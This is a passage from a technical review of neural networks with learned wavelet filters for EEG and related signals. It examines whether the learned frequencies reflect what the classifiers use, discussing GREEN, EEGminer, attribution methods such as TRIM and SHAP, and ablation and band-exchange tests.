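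Another wavelet settled at 0.25 Hz in all five random starts, which was surprising because Paillard and colleagues had already filtered the recordings to remove activity below 1 Hz. Its output was about a tenth as strong as one would otherwise expect. When they inspected one person's recording, they saw what looked like physiological oscillations in this weak signal. They concluded that the slow activity was relevant to the task and that the network had recovered what remained of it after filtering.

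This is possible because a high-pass filter weakens slow activity without erasing it. If the filter weakens everyone's slow activity by the same factor, the logarithm turns that factor into a constant that need not affect later layers.

They also suggest that the lowest and highest wavelets serve as reference levels. Suppose one person's alpha power is 4 with eyes open and 12 with eyes closed, and a second person's is 12 and 36. A power of 12 means closed eyes in the first person and open eyes in the second. If their background power is 2 and 6 respectively, the ratio of alpha to background is 2 with eyes open and 6 with eyes closed in both people. The logarithm turns this ratio into a difference, which the later layers can easily compute.

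A reference level alone does not explain why the five starts agreed, though. If any frequency outside the alpha band could serve as the reference, random starts should have led to a range of values. Something else must have favoured 0.25 Hz, and there are at least three candidates.

Eye movement is the most worrying. Blinks and slow eye movements produce large, slow voltages on the scalp, and they differ between open and closed eyes. Paillard and colleagues removed these artefacts from this dataset because they would have made the task trivial, but removal methods are imperfect. People at rest often blink about 15 times a minute, or 0.25 times a second. That may be a coincidence, and the signal from irregular blinks spreads over many frequencies, but it is a reason to check for remaining eye artefacts.

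The wavelet may also respond to activity well above its nominal frequency. Paillard and colleagues describe the low and high wavelets as broader than the one at 9 Hz. If the low one had a standard deviation of 1 Hz, it would respond at 75 per cent of its peak to activity at 1 Hz and at 22 per cent to activity at 2 Hz. It would also pass a constant offset at 97 per cent of its peak, so it would be a smoothing filter rather than a wavelet. The weak output is evidence against a filter quite this wide, since brain activity just above 1 Hz is usually strong, but a narrower filter could still make the nominal frequency misleading.

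The third candidate is a lower frequency limit in the software. A programmer might choose 0.25 Hz because it is a round value, exactly two octaves below 1 Hz. If there is such a limit, training could push the wavelet to it from every starting point, as may have happened near 30 Hz in the gravity-wave network of Stock and Anderson. GREEN's code is public, so this is easy to check.

Removing the 0.25 Hz wavelet would confirm that the network needs it but would not explain why. Exchanging slow activity between recordings would be more informative. For each test recording, one could replace everything below 4 Hz with the same band from another recording before the network receives it. The explanations predict different results:

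| Role of the slow activity | Exchange with the same person, eyes in the other state | Exchange with another person, eyes in the same state |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | No change |
| Differs between open and closed eyes | Predictions move towards the wrong answer | Little change |
| Reference level for each person | Little change | More errors |

If the slow activity itself differs between the two states, repeating the exchange at only the frontal electrodes would help distinguish eye signals from brain signals, because voltages from the eyes are strongest there. Exchanging the bands below and above 1 Hz separately would show whether the wavelet's label is correct.

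Paillard and colleagues leave such questions open. They write that gauging the effect of a network's components is "fundamentally different" from estimating the importance of its variables, and they recommend permutation tests as future work. These tests shuffle an input to see how much less accurate the predictions become.

### A network with readable later layers

EEGminer classifies much more directly from its wavelets, because almost no processing follows the filters. Ludwig and colleagues gave each electrode two filters, each with a learned centre frequency, width and shape. The shape can stay a bell curve, which corresponds to a Morlet wavelet, or become flatter on top. One version of the network measures the average strength of each filter's output, standardises it and computes a weighted sum, with one weight per filter. For 14 electrodes, this version has 84 filter parameters, 28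 weights and a constant.

These 113 numbers show both the frequency and its role. A filter with a weight of zero does not affect the score, and the training penalty drives many weights towards zero. The size of a weight shows how much the score changes when that filter's output rises by one standard deviation. The weights therefore describe the score accurately, almost by construction, but they do not necessarily describe the brain accurately. When two electrodes carry nearly the same signal, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and the choice may be arbitrary.

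Ludwig and colleagues collected recordings from 761 volunteers at the Science Museum in London, who rested for 30 seconds and then listened to 30 song excerpts. They also used existing recordings of 15 people watching emotional film clips. The table compares EEGminer with a linear classifier that used six standard frequency bands. Each score is the proportion of a class that the system recognised, averaged over the classes, so guessing gives 0.50.

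| Task | Learned filters | Fixed bands |
|---|---|---|
| Music or rest | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.04 |
| Female or male | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |
| Positive or negative emotion | 0.75 ± 0.11 | 0.75 ± 0.12 |

As with GREEN, learning the frequencies did not help predict sex. It did not clearly help with the other tasks either, but the learned filters are easier to interpret because there are 28 of them instead of 84 fixed features.

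The filters for music and rest all started with the same wide band and narrowed to bands that included alpha at the back of the head and theta at an electrode on the left. Ludwig and colleagues trained the network ten times, leaving out a different group of people each time, and report that the filters were stable. That is encouraging, but any two training sets shared about eight ninths of their people, and every run started from the same filters. Training on two separate halves of the volunteers would be a harder test. The filters for sex and emotion may be less stable, because Ludwig and colleagues found them difficult to average across runs and show only the best run.

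The music result has a different weakness. Rest always came first, so a filter that appears to separate music from rest may actually separate the start of the session from later on, when people are more tired or the electrodes have shifted. In either case, the weights would accurately reflect what the classifier uses. Playing the music first for half the volunteers would have separated the effect of music from the effect of time.

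### Accuracy without the learned values

More recent studies have used learned wavelets on brain signals without showing what the wavelets learned. Velut, Thielen and colleagues (2026), in *Neurophysiological screening of individual variability for robust decoding in c-VEP-based BCI*, applied GREEN to a brain–computer interface. Five targets on a screen flash in different patterns, and the network uses a person's brain responses to predict which target they are looking at. For each of the 24 people in the data, the network was trained on 22 seconds of that person's recordings, either alone or together with a full set of recordings from one other person.

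With thorough preprocessing fitted to each person, GREEN chose the right target 92 per cent of the time when trained on that person alone and 93 per cent when also trained on another person's data. The two other kinds of decoder, a convolutional network and a simpler linear classifier, lost accuracy when trained on two people. Velut and colleagues suggest that the learned wavelets may be the main reason GREEN did not, since the same feature can lie in different frequency bands in different people.

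Their own results suggest that the preprocessing mattered more for accuracy than the learned wavelets. With minimal preprocessing, GREEN chose the right target only 28 and 34 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. When they fitted the thorough preprocessing to both people together, GREEN's accuracy on individual flashes fell from 80 to 72 per cent. All these versions had learned wavelets, so the wavelets alone cannot have preserved the accuracy.

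The network's learned frequencies would also be hard to interpret. It had 22 wavelets between 1 and about 21 Hz, but each piece of signal lasted only 0.35 seconds, about a third of a cycle at 1 Hz. A window that short can only separate frequencies at least about 3 Hz apart, so the range has room for roughly seven distinct bands. The 22 wavelets must therefore overlap heavily, and many different sets of frequencies would work equally well. Velut and colleagues remark that the wavelet outputs lose interpretable information about frequency, and they measured band power separately.

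*RatioWaveNet* exists in two versions, both for guessing which movement a person is imagining. Instead of a centre frequency, each of its four levels has a dilation factor, which stretches a standard pair of low-pass and high-pass filters. Siino, Bonomo and colleagues (2026), in *RatioWaveNet*, call these factors learnable and say that they adapt to the rhythms of imagined movement. The only values they give are 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and 9/5, and they leave factors suited to individual people to future work. In the earlier preprint, also called *RatioWaveNet*, Siino, Bonomo and colleagues (2025) use the same four values as the starting point and give a formula for learning others:

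s = 1 + 3/(1 + exp(−z/κ))

Here z is the learned number and κ is a constant, so the factor s stays between 1 and 4. The training error includes a penalty for moving z away from its starting value and another for letting two factors come close together. Even if the trained factors were known, they would partly reflect these penalties, which alone would produce four well-separated values near the starting ones.

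It is also unclear which frequencies the factors select, and so what they mean physiologically, because this depends on how the code applies them. A standard filter pair splits the spectrum in the middle, at 62.5 Hz for 250 samples per second, and stretching it by a factor s moves the split to 62.5/s. If each factor stretches the original filters, as printed in both papers, the four splits fall at about 42, 38, 36 and 35 Hz. Alpha and beta activity, which matters most for imagined movement, would then stay together in the slow part. If each factor instead stretches the filters of the previous level, the splits fall at about 42, 25, 14 and 8 Hz, which fits the bands that the 2026 paper describes.

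Siino and colleagues' evidence that the network is interpretable is mainly time–frequency plots of the recordings. According to their abstract, these plots support the claim that the wavelet features are physiologically meaningful, but in the results they find no distinctive or consistent patterns in the plots, within or between people.

The accuracy results compare networks with and without the whole wavelet stage, so they do not isolate the effect of learning the factors. On a dataset of nine people imagining four kinds of movement, adding the stage raised accuracy from 79.36 to 82.14 per cent, but the difference was not significant. The 82.14 per cent came from the best of five runs, which averaged 80.59 per cent.

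### Learned frequencies as hypotheses

A learned frequency can be useful to a neuroscientist even if it does not faithfully explain the network. Paillard and colleagues describe two ways to derive a biomarker from GREEN. Researchers can use what the network has learned as a guide to defining an explicit measure, such as a ratio of power in two bands, or they can use the network's output itself as the biomarker.

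An explicitly defined biomarker can be tested without knowing how the network used the wavelet that led to it. Suppose the 9 Hz wavelet leads someone to define a biomarker as power between 8 and 10 Hz at the back of the head. They can fix that definition, record new people with their eyes open and closed, and compare the two conditions with a paired test.

Testing fewer candidates also makes a real effect easier to detect. With 26 electrodes, 49 fixed wavelets give 1,274 power values to compare, and a standard correction for that many tests requires a p-value below 0.00004. Three learned wavelets give 78 values and a threshold of 0.0006. The correction can matter even with a few candidates. Velut and colleagues correlated people's accuracy with ordinary power in four bands and reported significant results for delta (p < 0.001), theta (p = 0.035) and alpha (p = 0.036). Correcting for four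 tests lowers the threshold to 0.0125, which only delta meets.

Using a network to pick out features can reduce the number of comparisons to test, but only if the tests use new people. Ludwig and colleagues checked EEGminer's findings with averages and t-tests, most of which agreed with what the network had learned. For example, in the version that measures correlations between electrodes, the seven most important features for predicting sex all differed strongly between women and men. But the test data included the people the network was trained on. Training a network to find differences will turn up some that exist only in the training data, and a t-test on the same data will tend to confirm them. The equivalent search with fixed bands covers 3,486 correlations, of which about 174 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance alone. The tests show that the network's features are really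 present in its data, but not that the same differences exist in other people.

Learned wavelets can also miss important frequencies. A bank trained to be as small as possible may leave out a frequency that carries the same information as one it already includes, even if both change with the disease. The absence of a learned wavelet at 20 Hz is therefore not a reason to stop measuring at that frequency.

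The 0.25 Hz wavelet is a useful lead in this sense, whatever its cause. In one ordinary experiment, researchers could record new people without removing slow activity, add electrodes beside the eyes, and compare slow power between eyes open and eyes closed, both before and after subtracting the eye signals. If the difference disappears after the subtraction, the lead was an artefact.

Whether the learned frequencies show what the network uses matters much more when the network's output is itself the biomarker. If the output depends partly on eye-movement signals left in the recording, it may change at a hospital that removes them more thoroughly, even though the patients are no different. The learned frequencies would be the same at both hospitals, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

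## Tests that compare the parameters with the network's behaviour

The most reliable way to find out whether a network uses a filter is to change the filter and run the network again. If the output changes, the later layers respond to that filter, which can't be determined from the learned scales alone.

### Disabling one filter

The simplest test replaces one filter's output with a constant and counts the extra errors. The choice of constant can decide the result. Suppose a layer has two filters, at 10 and 20 Hz, and measures the power of each output. In class A both powers are always 4, and in class B both are always 1. The later layers compute a score and return "class A" if it is above 3. The four networks below have identical scales, and each classifies every unaltered recording correctly. The table gives their accuracy after three changes to the 10 Hz power:

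| How the later layers compute the score | Set to 0 | Set to its average, 2.5 | Taken from a recording of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz power only | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Average of the two powers | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Larger of the two powers | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 20 Hz power only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Setting the 10 Hz power to 0 makes the averaging network look as dependent on 10 Hz as the network that uses only 10 Hz, because a power of 0, which never occurs in the data, pulls the average below the threshold whatever the 20 Hz filter detects. When the power is set to 2.5 instead, the averaging network makes no errors.

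The network that takes the larger power has the opposite problem. It makes no errors with either constant, because the 20 Hz filter supplies the same information, so the test can't distinguish it from the network that ignores 10 Hz. Disabling each filter alone and then both together would expose the redundancy, since this network can lose either filter but not both. Testing every combination is easy with two filters, but a bank of 40 has 780 pairs and about a trillion possible combinations.

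*Programmable Optical Spectrum Shapers as Computing Primitives for Accelerating Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports this kind of redundancy in a bank of 16 optical filters rather than wavelets, where up to four filters could be removed without a significant loss of accuracy. If the later layers are retrained after each removal, unchanged accuracy shows that the remaining filters carry enough information, but not that the original network ignored the removed ones.

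Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that disables single filters in a trainable wavelet layer and compares the effect of disabling each one with that filter's learned parameters. Chowdhury and colleagues report ablations of SincDPNet, but these assess its front end as a whole. Testing 40 filters individually would take 40 extra passes through the test recordings and no training.

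### Removing a frequency band from the input

Disabling a 10 Hz filter in a bank of closely spaced filters still lets 10 Hz activity through, because the neighbouring filters also pass it. Removing activity around 10 Hz from the recordings takes it out of the input to every filter.

The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. In the earlier calculation, the difference between a 10 Hz and an 11 Hz filter responded most strongly near 8.5 and 12.5 Hz. Disabling either filter would ruin that difference, but removing the narrow band between 10 and 11 Hz from the input would change little. Running both tests would therefore show that the centre frequencies are poor labels for the frequencies the classifier uses, whereas disabling filters alone would seem to confirm that 10 and 11 Hz matter.

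*EEG-Xplain* (2026) combines band removal with an attribution method. For each electrode and each of five bands, it makes a copy x′ of the recording x with that band filtered out of that electrode. It then applies Integrated Gradients, which gives each sample t of the electrode the score

(x(t) − x′(t)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(t) dα

Here f is the network's output for a class, and the integral averages the gradient along a straight path from x′ to x. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so running the network on both recordings and subtracting the outputs gives the same total for a band. The integral only adds detail about when the band mattered.

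*EEG-Xplain* calls the result a causal contribution, which is correct for this network and this pair of recordings. But no brain may ever produce a recording like the altered one. Alpha activity usually spreads across many electrodes, and the test removes it from one while leaving it in the neighbouring electrodes. If the network can use those neighbours instead, every electrode may score close to zero even though the prediction depends on alpha.

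Rescaling causes another difficulty. Suppose alpha makes up 60 per cent of a recording's variance, and the network's first step sets the variance of every recording to 1. If alpha is removed, this step makes the rest of the signal 1/√0.4, or 1.58, times as large as it would be with alpha present. The prediction might then change because beta activity became stronger, not because alpha was missing.

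In *EEG-based Visual Retrieval and Reconstruction* (2026), networks had to identify from EEG which of 200 images a person had seen. Removing the gamma band, defined there as 30–50 Hz, had little effect on accuracy. This suggests that the networks did not need gamma activity, but the gamma band could still contain information that they also got from other bands.

The closest thing to a comparison between learned wavelet parameters and behaviour comes from *Neural Visual Decoding via Cognitive guided Adaptive Blurring and Information Constrained Alignment* (2026). Its wavelet module, IBWave, learns both scales and a weight for each band, and training gave beta the most weight. The paper compares it with fixed filters on another task with 200 images:

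| Frequencies available | Correct image ranked first |
|---|---|
| Below 8 Hz | 46.5% |
| 8–40 Hz | 58.1% |
| Above 40 Hz | 20.4% |
| Learned scales and weights | 70.3% |

Of the three fixed bands, the middle one (8–40 Hz) did best, which the paper describes as consistent with the large beta weight. The agreement is loose, because this band also includes alpha and some gamma. All three bands did far better than guessing, which would give an accuracy of 0.5 per cent, so each contains a good deal of information, and IBWave may do better simply because it can combine them. Removing beta from the input of the trained IBWave network would test its weights much more directly.

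*Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025), a thesis, distinguishes the frequencies a filter passes from those it is sensitive to in real recordings. It measures the first by feeding random noise into a trained network and examining the spectrum of each filter's output, and the second by disturbing the frequency content of real inputs. Learned scales correspond to the first measurement, which can differ from the second because the noise has equal power at all frequencies, while brain recordings are much stronger at low ones. A filter that passes 5 and 40 Hz equally well will usually react far more to a disturbance at 5 Hz.

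### Exchanging a band between classes

The exchange proposed earlier for slow brain activity works for any frequency band. A replacement taken from a recording of the other class has a realistic strength but is evidence for the wrong class.

The exchange distinguishes two networks that neither constant could, as the last column of the first table shows. Accuracy falls to 50 per cent for the network that takes the larger power, but stays at 100 per cent for the one that ignores 10 Hz. The network that depends on 10 Hz alone gets every recording wrong. This is especially strong evidence that it follows the exchanged band, because damage to the input would normally push a two-class network towards guessing, with accuracy near 50 per cent rather than far below it.

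Recordings with exchanged bands can still be unlike the training data. In the example, strong 10 Hz activity always came with strong 20 Hz activity, so training never determined how the network should respond to one without the other. Splicing two recordings can also disrupt the relative timing of the bands. Exchanging bands between recordings of the same class serves as a control, because any resulting errors must come from the editing or from ordinary variation within the class.

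A transplanted band may also carry signals unrelated to the damage. If all the recordings of damaged bearings came from one amplifier, its hum would be transplanted with the band, and the network might be responding to the hum. The arXiv searches found no published example of this test either.

### Attributions for wavelet coefficients

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the network's output, without a separate experiment for every part. They normally score samples or pixels. *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (Singh, Ha and colleagues, 2020) showed how to score frequencies or wavelet coefficients instead. Its method, TRIM, works on a trained network, which need not contain wavelets.

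TRIM first transforms the input x into coefficients w = Ψx. It then places the inverse transform in front of the network:

f′(w) = f(Ψ⁻¹w + r), where r = x − Ψ⁻¹(Ψx)

The remainder r is the part of the input that the transform does not reproduce. With r included, the network receives exactly the original input, so its output is unchanged. Any attribution method can then score the entries of w. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, point out that without r the gradient might describe how the network responds to an altered input unlike its training data.

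For an orthonormal wavelet transform, whose wavelets have unit energy and do not overlap in the inner-product sense, the gradient takes a simple form:

∂f′/∂w(j, n) = Σₜ ∂f/∂x(t) · ψⱼₙ(t)

This is the wavelet transform of the network's ordinary gradient. It adds no information about the network, but it sorts what the gradient contains by scale and position, which may make it much easier to interpret.

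Gradients have a known weakness when features can substitute for each other. For example, if a network uses the larger of two powers, and these are 4.0 at 10 Hz and 4.1 at 20 Hz, the gradient with respect to the 10 Hz power is zero, although either power would have been enough.

Singh and colleagues checked TRIM on 500 artificial datasets. Each was made of random numbers, and the label depended on whether the strength of one randomly chosen frequency was above its median. They trained a network on each dataset and checked which frequency each attribution method scored highest. Contextual decomposition picked the wrong one in 0.4 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 to 4.2 per cent for three popular alternatives, including Integrated Gradients. These error rates are low, but the frequencies were independent of one another, so no other frequency could score highly by being correlated with the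 right one.

Singh and colleagues then studied a network that estimates Ω_m, the density of matter in the universe, from simulated maps of mass. They wanted partly to check that the network was not relying on artefacts of the simulation. The attribution scores peaked at an angular frequency near 10,000, which they link to galaxy clusters. At the maps' resolution, a pattern of this frequency repeats about every 2.7 pixels, close to the limit of 2 pixels for the finest pattern a map can hold. Artefacts are a real possibility at that scale, and the attribution scores alone cannot rule them out.

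### Adaptive wavelet distillation

*Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* goes a step further and uses TRIM scores to design a wavelet. The method, AWD, starts with a trained network and adjusts a discrete wavelet transform so that as few coefficients as possible account for the network's sensitivity. It learns a low-pass filter h with N entries, which also determines the high-pass filter:

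g(n) = (−1)ⁿ · h(N − 1 − n)

If h has the two entries 0.707 and 0.707, for instance, g has 0.707 and −0.707, which is the Haar wavelet. For m training signals, AWD minimises

L = (1/m)·Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + (1/m)·Σᵢ W(xᵢ) + γ·Σᵢ ‖TRIM(Ψxᵢ)‖₁

In the first term, x̂ is the signal rebuilt from its coefficients, so the term penalises lost information. The second keeps the coefficients sparse and the wavelet valid:

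W(x) = λ·‖Ψx‖₁ + (Σₙ h(n) − √2)² + (Σₙ g(n))² + (‖h‖² − 1)² + Σ_ω (|H(ω)|² + |H(ω + π)|² − 2)² + Σₖ (Σₙ h(n)·h(n − 2k) − δₖ)²

Here H is the frequency response of h, and δₖ is 1 for k = 0 and 0 otherwise. The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, so λ controls how strongly AWD favours small coefficients. The zero-mean condition requires g to sum to zero. The last two penalties split the signal's energy properly between the low and high bands and keep shifted copies of the filter from overlapping.

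The third term of L contains the distillation. Its TRIM scores are plain gradients, and γ sets their weight. For example, if the network's gradient has a total energy of 1 and one wavelet matches it exactly, the scores are 1 and 0, which sum to 1. If two wavelets share its energy equally, the scores are 0.71 each, which sum to 1.41. Minimising the sum therefore favours wavelets shaped like the patterns to which the network responds.

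AWD fits its wavelet after the network has been trained, so the distillation term depends on the whole network's behaviour. In a trainable wavelet layer, the wavelets and later layers train together. Unlike such a layer, AWD learns one wavelet shape and keeps its scales fixed, each twice the previous one. The learned shape therefore shows what pattern the network responds to, but the TRIM scores are needed to see at which scales.

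### A network with a known wavelet

The synthetic test used signals of 64 random numbers. The researchers transformed each with a standard wavelet, Daubechies 5, and built the target from three coefficients at one scale:

y = 2w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃ + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. A three-layer network trained on 50,000 signals explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in 5,000 others. AWD then had to recover the Daubechies wavelet from the network.

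The design is good because white noise coefficients have the same distribution in every orthonormal transform, so only the network's gradients could lead to the choice of Daubechies 5. The absolute gradients add up to about 6 in that basis, but would add up to 27.7 in a basis that spread them evenly over all 64 coefficients.

The researchers started AWD from three filters: a noisy version of the correct wavelet, Daubechies 5, and two other standard wavelets, Symlet 5 and Coiflet 2. The noisy and Coiflet starts ended almost exactly at Daubechies 5, and the Symlet start moved considerably closer to it. But the researchers chose λ and γ to minimise the distance to the correct wavelet, which is impossible when that wavelet is unknown. This choice mattered because recovery from Symlet 5 was accurate only for large λ, and recovery from Coiflet 2 only for small λ.

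The network was also close to linear, so its gradient was nearly the same for every signal. Real classifiers can respond to different patterns in different recordings, in which case a single wavelet may summarise those patterns poorly.

### Results in cell biology and cosmology

In both real applications, the network predicts a number rather than a class. The first concerns how cells take in material through small pits coated with a protein called clathrin. The network used 40 measurements of clathrin brightness to predict the brightness of a second protein, auxilin, which arrives when the process succeeds. The researchers trained it on 2,936 traces and tested it on 1,005.

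After distillation, they kept the six largest coefficients at each of five scales and fitted a linear model to these 30 numbers. R² in the table is the share of the variance in auxilin that a model explains.

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Standard Daubechies 5 wavelet | 0.197 |
| Learned wavelet without the attribution term | 0.231 |
| Original network | 0.237 |
| AWD | 0.262 |

About half of the improvement over the standard wavelet comes from adapting the wavelet to the signals alone, and the rest comes from using the attributions. AWD also needed fewer coefficients, as the share with both a noticeable size and a noticeable attribution fell from 70.4 to 57.4 per cent. Its predictions ran over 200 times faster than the original network's.

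The chosen wavelet responds to a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, as biologists would expect. Its shape was stable over five runs but varied greatly with λ and γ. Most reasonable settings still gave some kind of edge detector. *Distilling neural networks into wavelet models using interpretations* (Ha, Singh and Yu, 2021) describes the model as having only 10 parameters. This count matches the number of entries in a Daubechies 5 filter but apparently leaves out the linear model's 30 weights.

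For cosmology, the researchers distilled a wavelet from a network that estimates Ω_m from mass maps. They used the central 3 × 3 part of the wavelet's filters to measure how steep the maps' peaks are, then matched each map's histogram of these values to the average histograms of ten simulated universes.

| Method | Typical error in Ω_m |
|---|---|
| Standard Daubechies 5 wavelet | 0.0157 |
| Laplace filter | 0.0137 |
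| Learned wavelet without the attribution term | 0.0135 |
| Roberts cross filter | 0.0126 |
| Original network | 0.0116 |
| AWD | 0.0103 |

The attribution term reduced the error by about a quarter, which is good evidence that the network's gradients contained useful information. The lead over the other methods is less clear, because the researchers tuned the histogram range for the wavelets on validation maps but used published settings for the Laplace and Roberts filters. Matching histograms also restricts the answer to ten values of Ω_m, all of which occur in the test maps, while an ordinary regression network can output any value in between.

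Neither table measures how well the distilled model describes the original network. Singh, Ha and Yu call this descriptive accuracy and distinguish it from predictive accuracy, the ability to get the right answer. AWD scores better than the network, so their predictions must differ. Reporting how closely the two models' predictions agree on test signals would provide the missing measurement. The wavelet may be a valuable discovery about clathrin but an incomplete explanation of the network.

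### Wavelet attributions for any network

Later papers score wavelet coefficients for larger networks. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) masks different coefficients of an image and observes the predictions, which requires running the network many times for each image. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients instead and applies the same method to sounds, images and three-dimensional scans.

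They test it by removing the highest-scoring coefficients step by step, and by adding them step by step to an empty input. If the scores are right, the network's confidence should fall quickly in the first case and rise quickly in the second. Their faithfulness score is the average confidence during insertion minus the average during deletion:

| Data | Best wavelet attribution | Best other method |
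|---|---|---|
| 400 everyday sounds | 0.197 | 0.264 |
| 1,000 photographs | 0.370 | 0.061 |
| 298 medical scans | 0.098 | 0.009 |

The wavelet scores clearly outperform the other methods on photographs but do worse than Integrated Gradients on sounds, the data most like the signals in this field. On sounds, the wavelet method scores 0.197 and Integrated Gradients is listed at 0.264. The listed figure does not match the difference between the insertion and deletion scores printed beside it, which is 0.220, but that is still higher than 0.197. The wavelet method was weak on the deletion test, where the network's confidence averaged about 0.25 as the top wavelet coefficients were removed, compared with 0.05 for Integrated Gradients. All these tests also run the network on partly erased inputs, so they have the same problems as band removal.

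Better support comes from a comparison with earlier experiments. Other researchers had filtered frequency bands out of images and found that networks trained to resist deliberate disturbances rely more on low frequencies. Kasmi and colleagues found the same pattern in their scores on 1,000 photographs.

In a further check, the researchers reset more and more of a network's layers to untrained values. The attributions changed, as they should, but the scores based on Integrated Gradients changed less than the others, because even a random network tends to favour coarse scales (low frequencies). High scores at low frequencies therefore show what a network has learned only if they exceed those of an untrained network with the same design.

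The choice of wavelet also affects the explanation. Kasmi and colleagues note that Haar wavelets describe an image by its sharp edges, while Daubechies wavelets bring out texture. In their view, this choice affects what kind of structure a person sees at a given place in the image, but not how important a scale is there.

### Fixed wavelets with SHAP scores

Another approach is to fix the wavelets and attribute the classifier's decision to their outputs. *Wavelet Scattering Transform for Interpretable Schizophrenia Biomarker Discovery and Classification* (Tawhid, Rafe and colleagues, 2026) did this with EEG from 84 adolescents, 45 of whom had schizophrenia. A fixed scattering transform produced 352 features for each of 16 electrodes, or 5,632 in total. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, classified 90.5 per cent of the adolescents correctly when each was left out of training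 in turn.

The team explained the forest with SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the output when its value is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features. Features that carry the same information tend to share the score, so ten near-copies of a decisive feature may each score low.

Tawhid and colleagues also tested which features differed between the groups, without using the classifier. Of the 1,255 significant features, 78.5 per cent were second-order, meaning they measure how the strength of a rhythm varies. That is only slightly above the 73 per cent of all the transform's outputs that are second-order, but the researchers conclude that such variation is the main signature of schizophrenia.

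By contrast, the five features with the highest SHAP scores were all first-order, which measure only the strength of a frequency band. The classifier may rely mostly on band strength, or the credit for second-order features may have been split among many overlapping ones, lowering the rank of each. Adding up the scores for each order would help to decide between these explanations.

Tawhid and colleagues present SHAP as independent support for their statistical findings, but the two rankings of electrodes come from the same 84 people and agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.43, p = 0.097). They applied SHAP to a forest trained on all 84 people, so it is not one of the 84 forests whose accuracy the study reports. That forest was trained on two-second segments, but for the SHAP analysis it received each person's averaged features.

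*Teager-Kaiser Energy Methods For EEG Feature Extraction In Biomedical Applications* (2025) partly checks its SHAP scores against the system's behaviour. For imagined movements, the scores were highest in the alpha and beta bands over the brain's movement areas. When the researchers restricted the system to six electrodes over those areas, alpha and beta together gave the best accuracy of the band choices they tried. This supports the scores, but it is better evidence of which bands are useful than of which bands the full system used.

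*xEEGNet* (2025), a network for classifying dementia, also uses frozen band filters and learns how to combine the electrodes. The values that reach its final layer correlate above 0.90 with average power in the corresponding bands. The band labels therefore still describe those values accurately, although the network learns no frequencies.

### What learned parameters can add

If attributions can be computed for any network, researchers do not need learned scales to find out which frequencies a network uses. Fixed filters also make training runs easier to compare, because a score for the 10 Hz filter refers to the same filter in every run.

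Learned wavelets can make ablation and attribution easier if they reduce the number of filters, but large filter banks don't have this advantage. With three filters, a researcher can test every combination of disabled filters in seven runs. SHAP scores for three outputs are also less likely to spread importance too widely than scores for 5,632 features.

The parameters can also help to check the attributions. If the recording enters the network only through the wavelet layer, the gradient with respect to the recording has to pass back through that layer's filters, so it cannot contain frequencies that all the filters block. If, according to the parameters, nothing above 30 Hz passes but the gradient is strong at 60 Hz, the conversion to hertz is wrong, perhaps because the filters are too short or the software spaces out their entries.

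A researcher could test Khan and Yener's claim on a trained network by removing a narrow frequency band from the test recordings, first at 1 Hz, then at 2 Hz, and so on, and plotting the loss of accuracy against frequency. They would then compare this curve with the filters' combined frequency response before and after training. If the learned scales show which frequencies the classifier uses, the curve should match the response after training better than the response before it.
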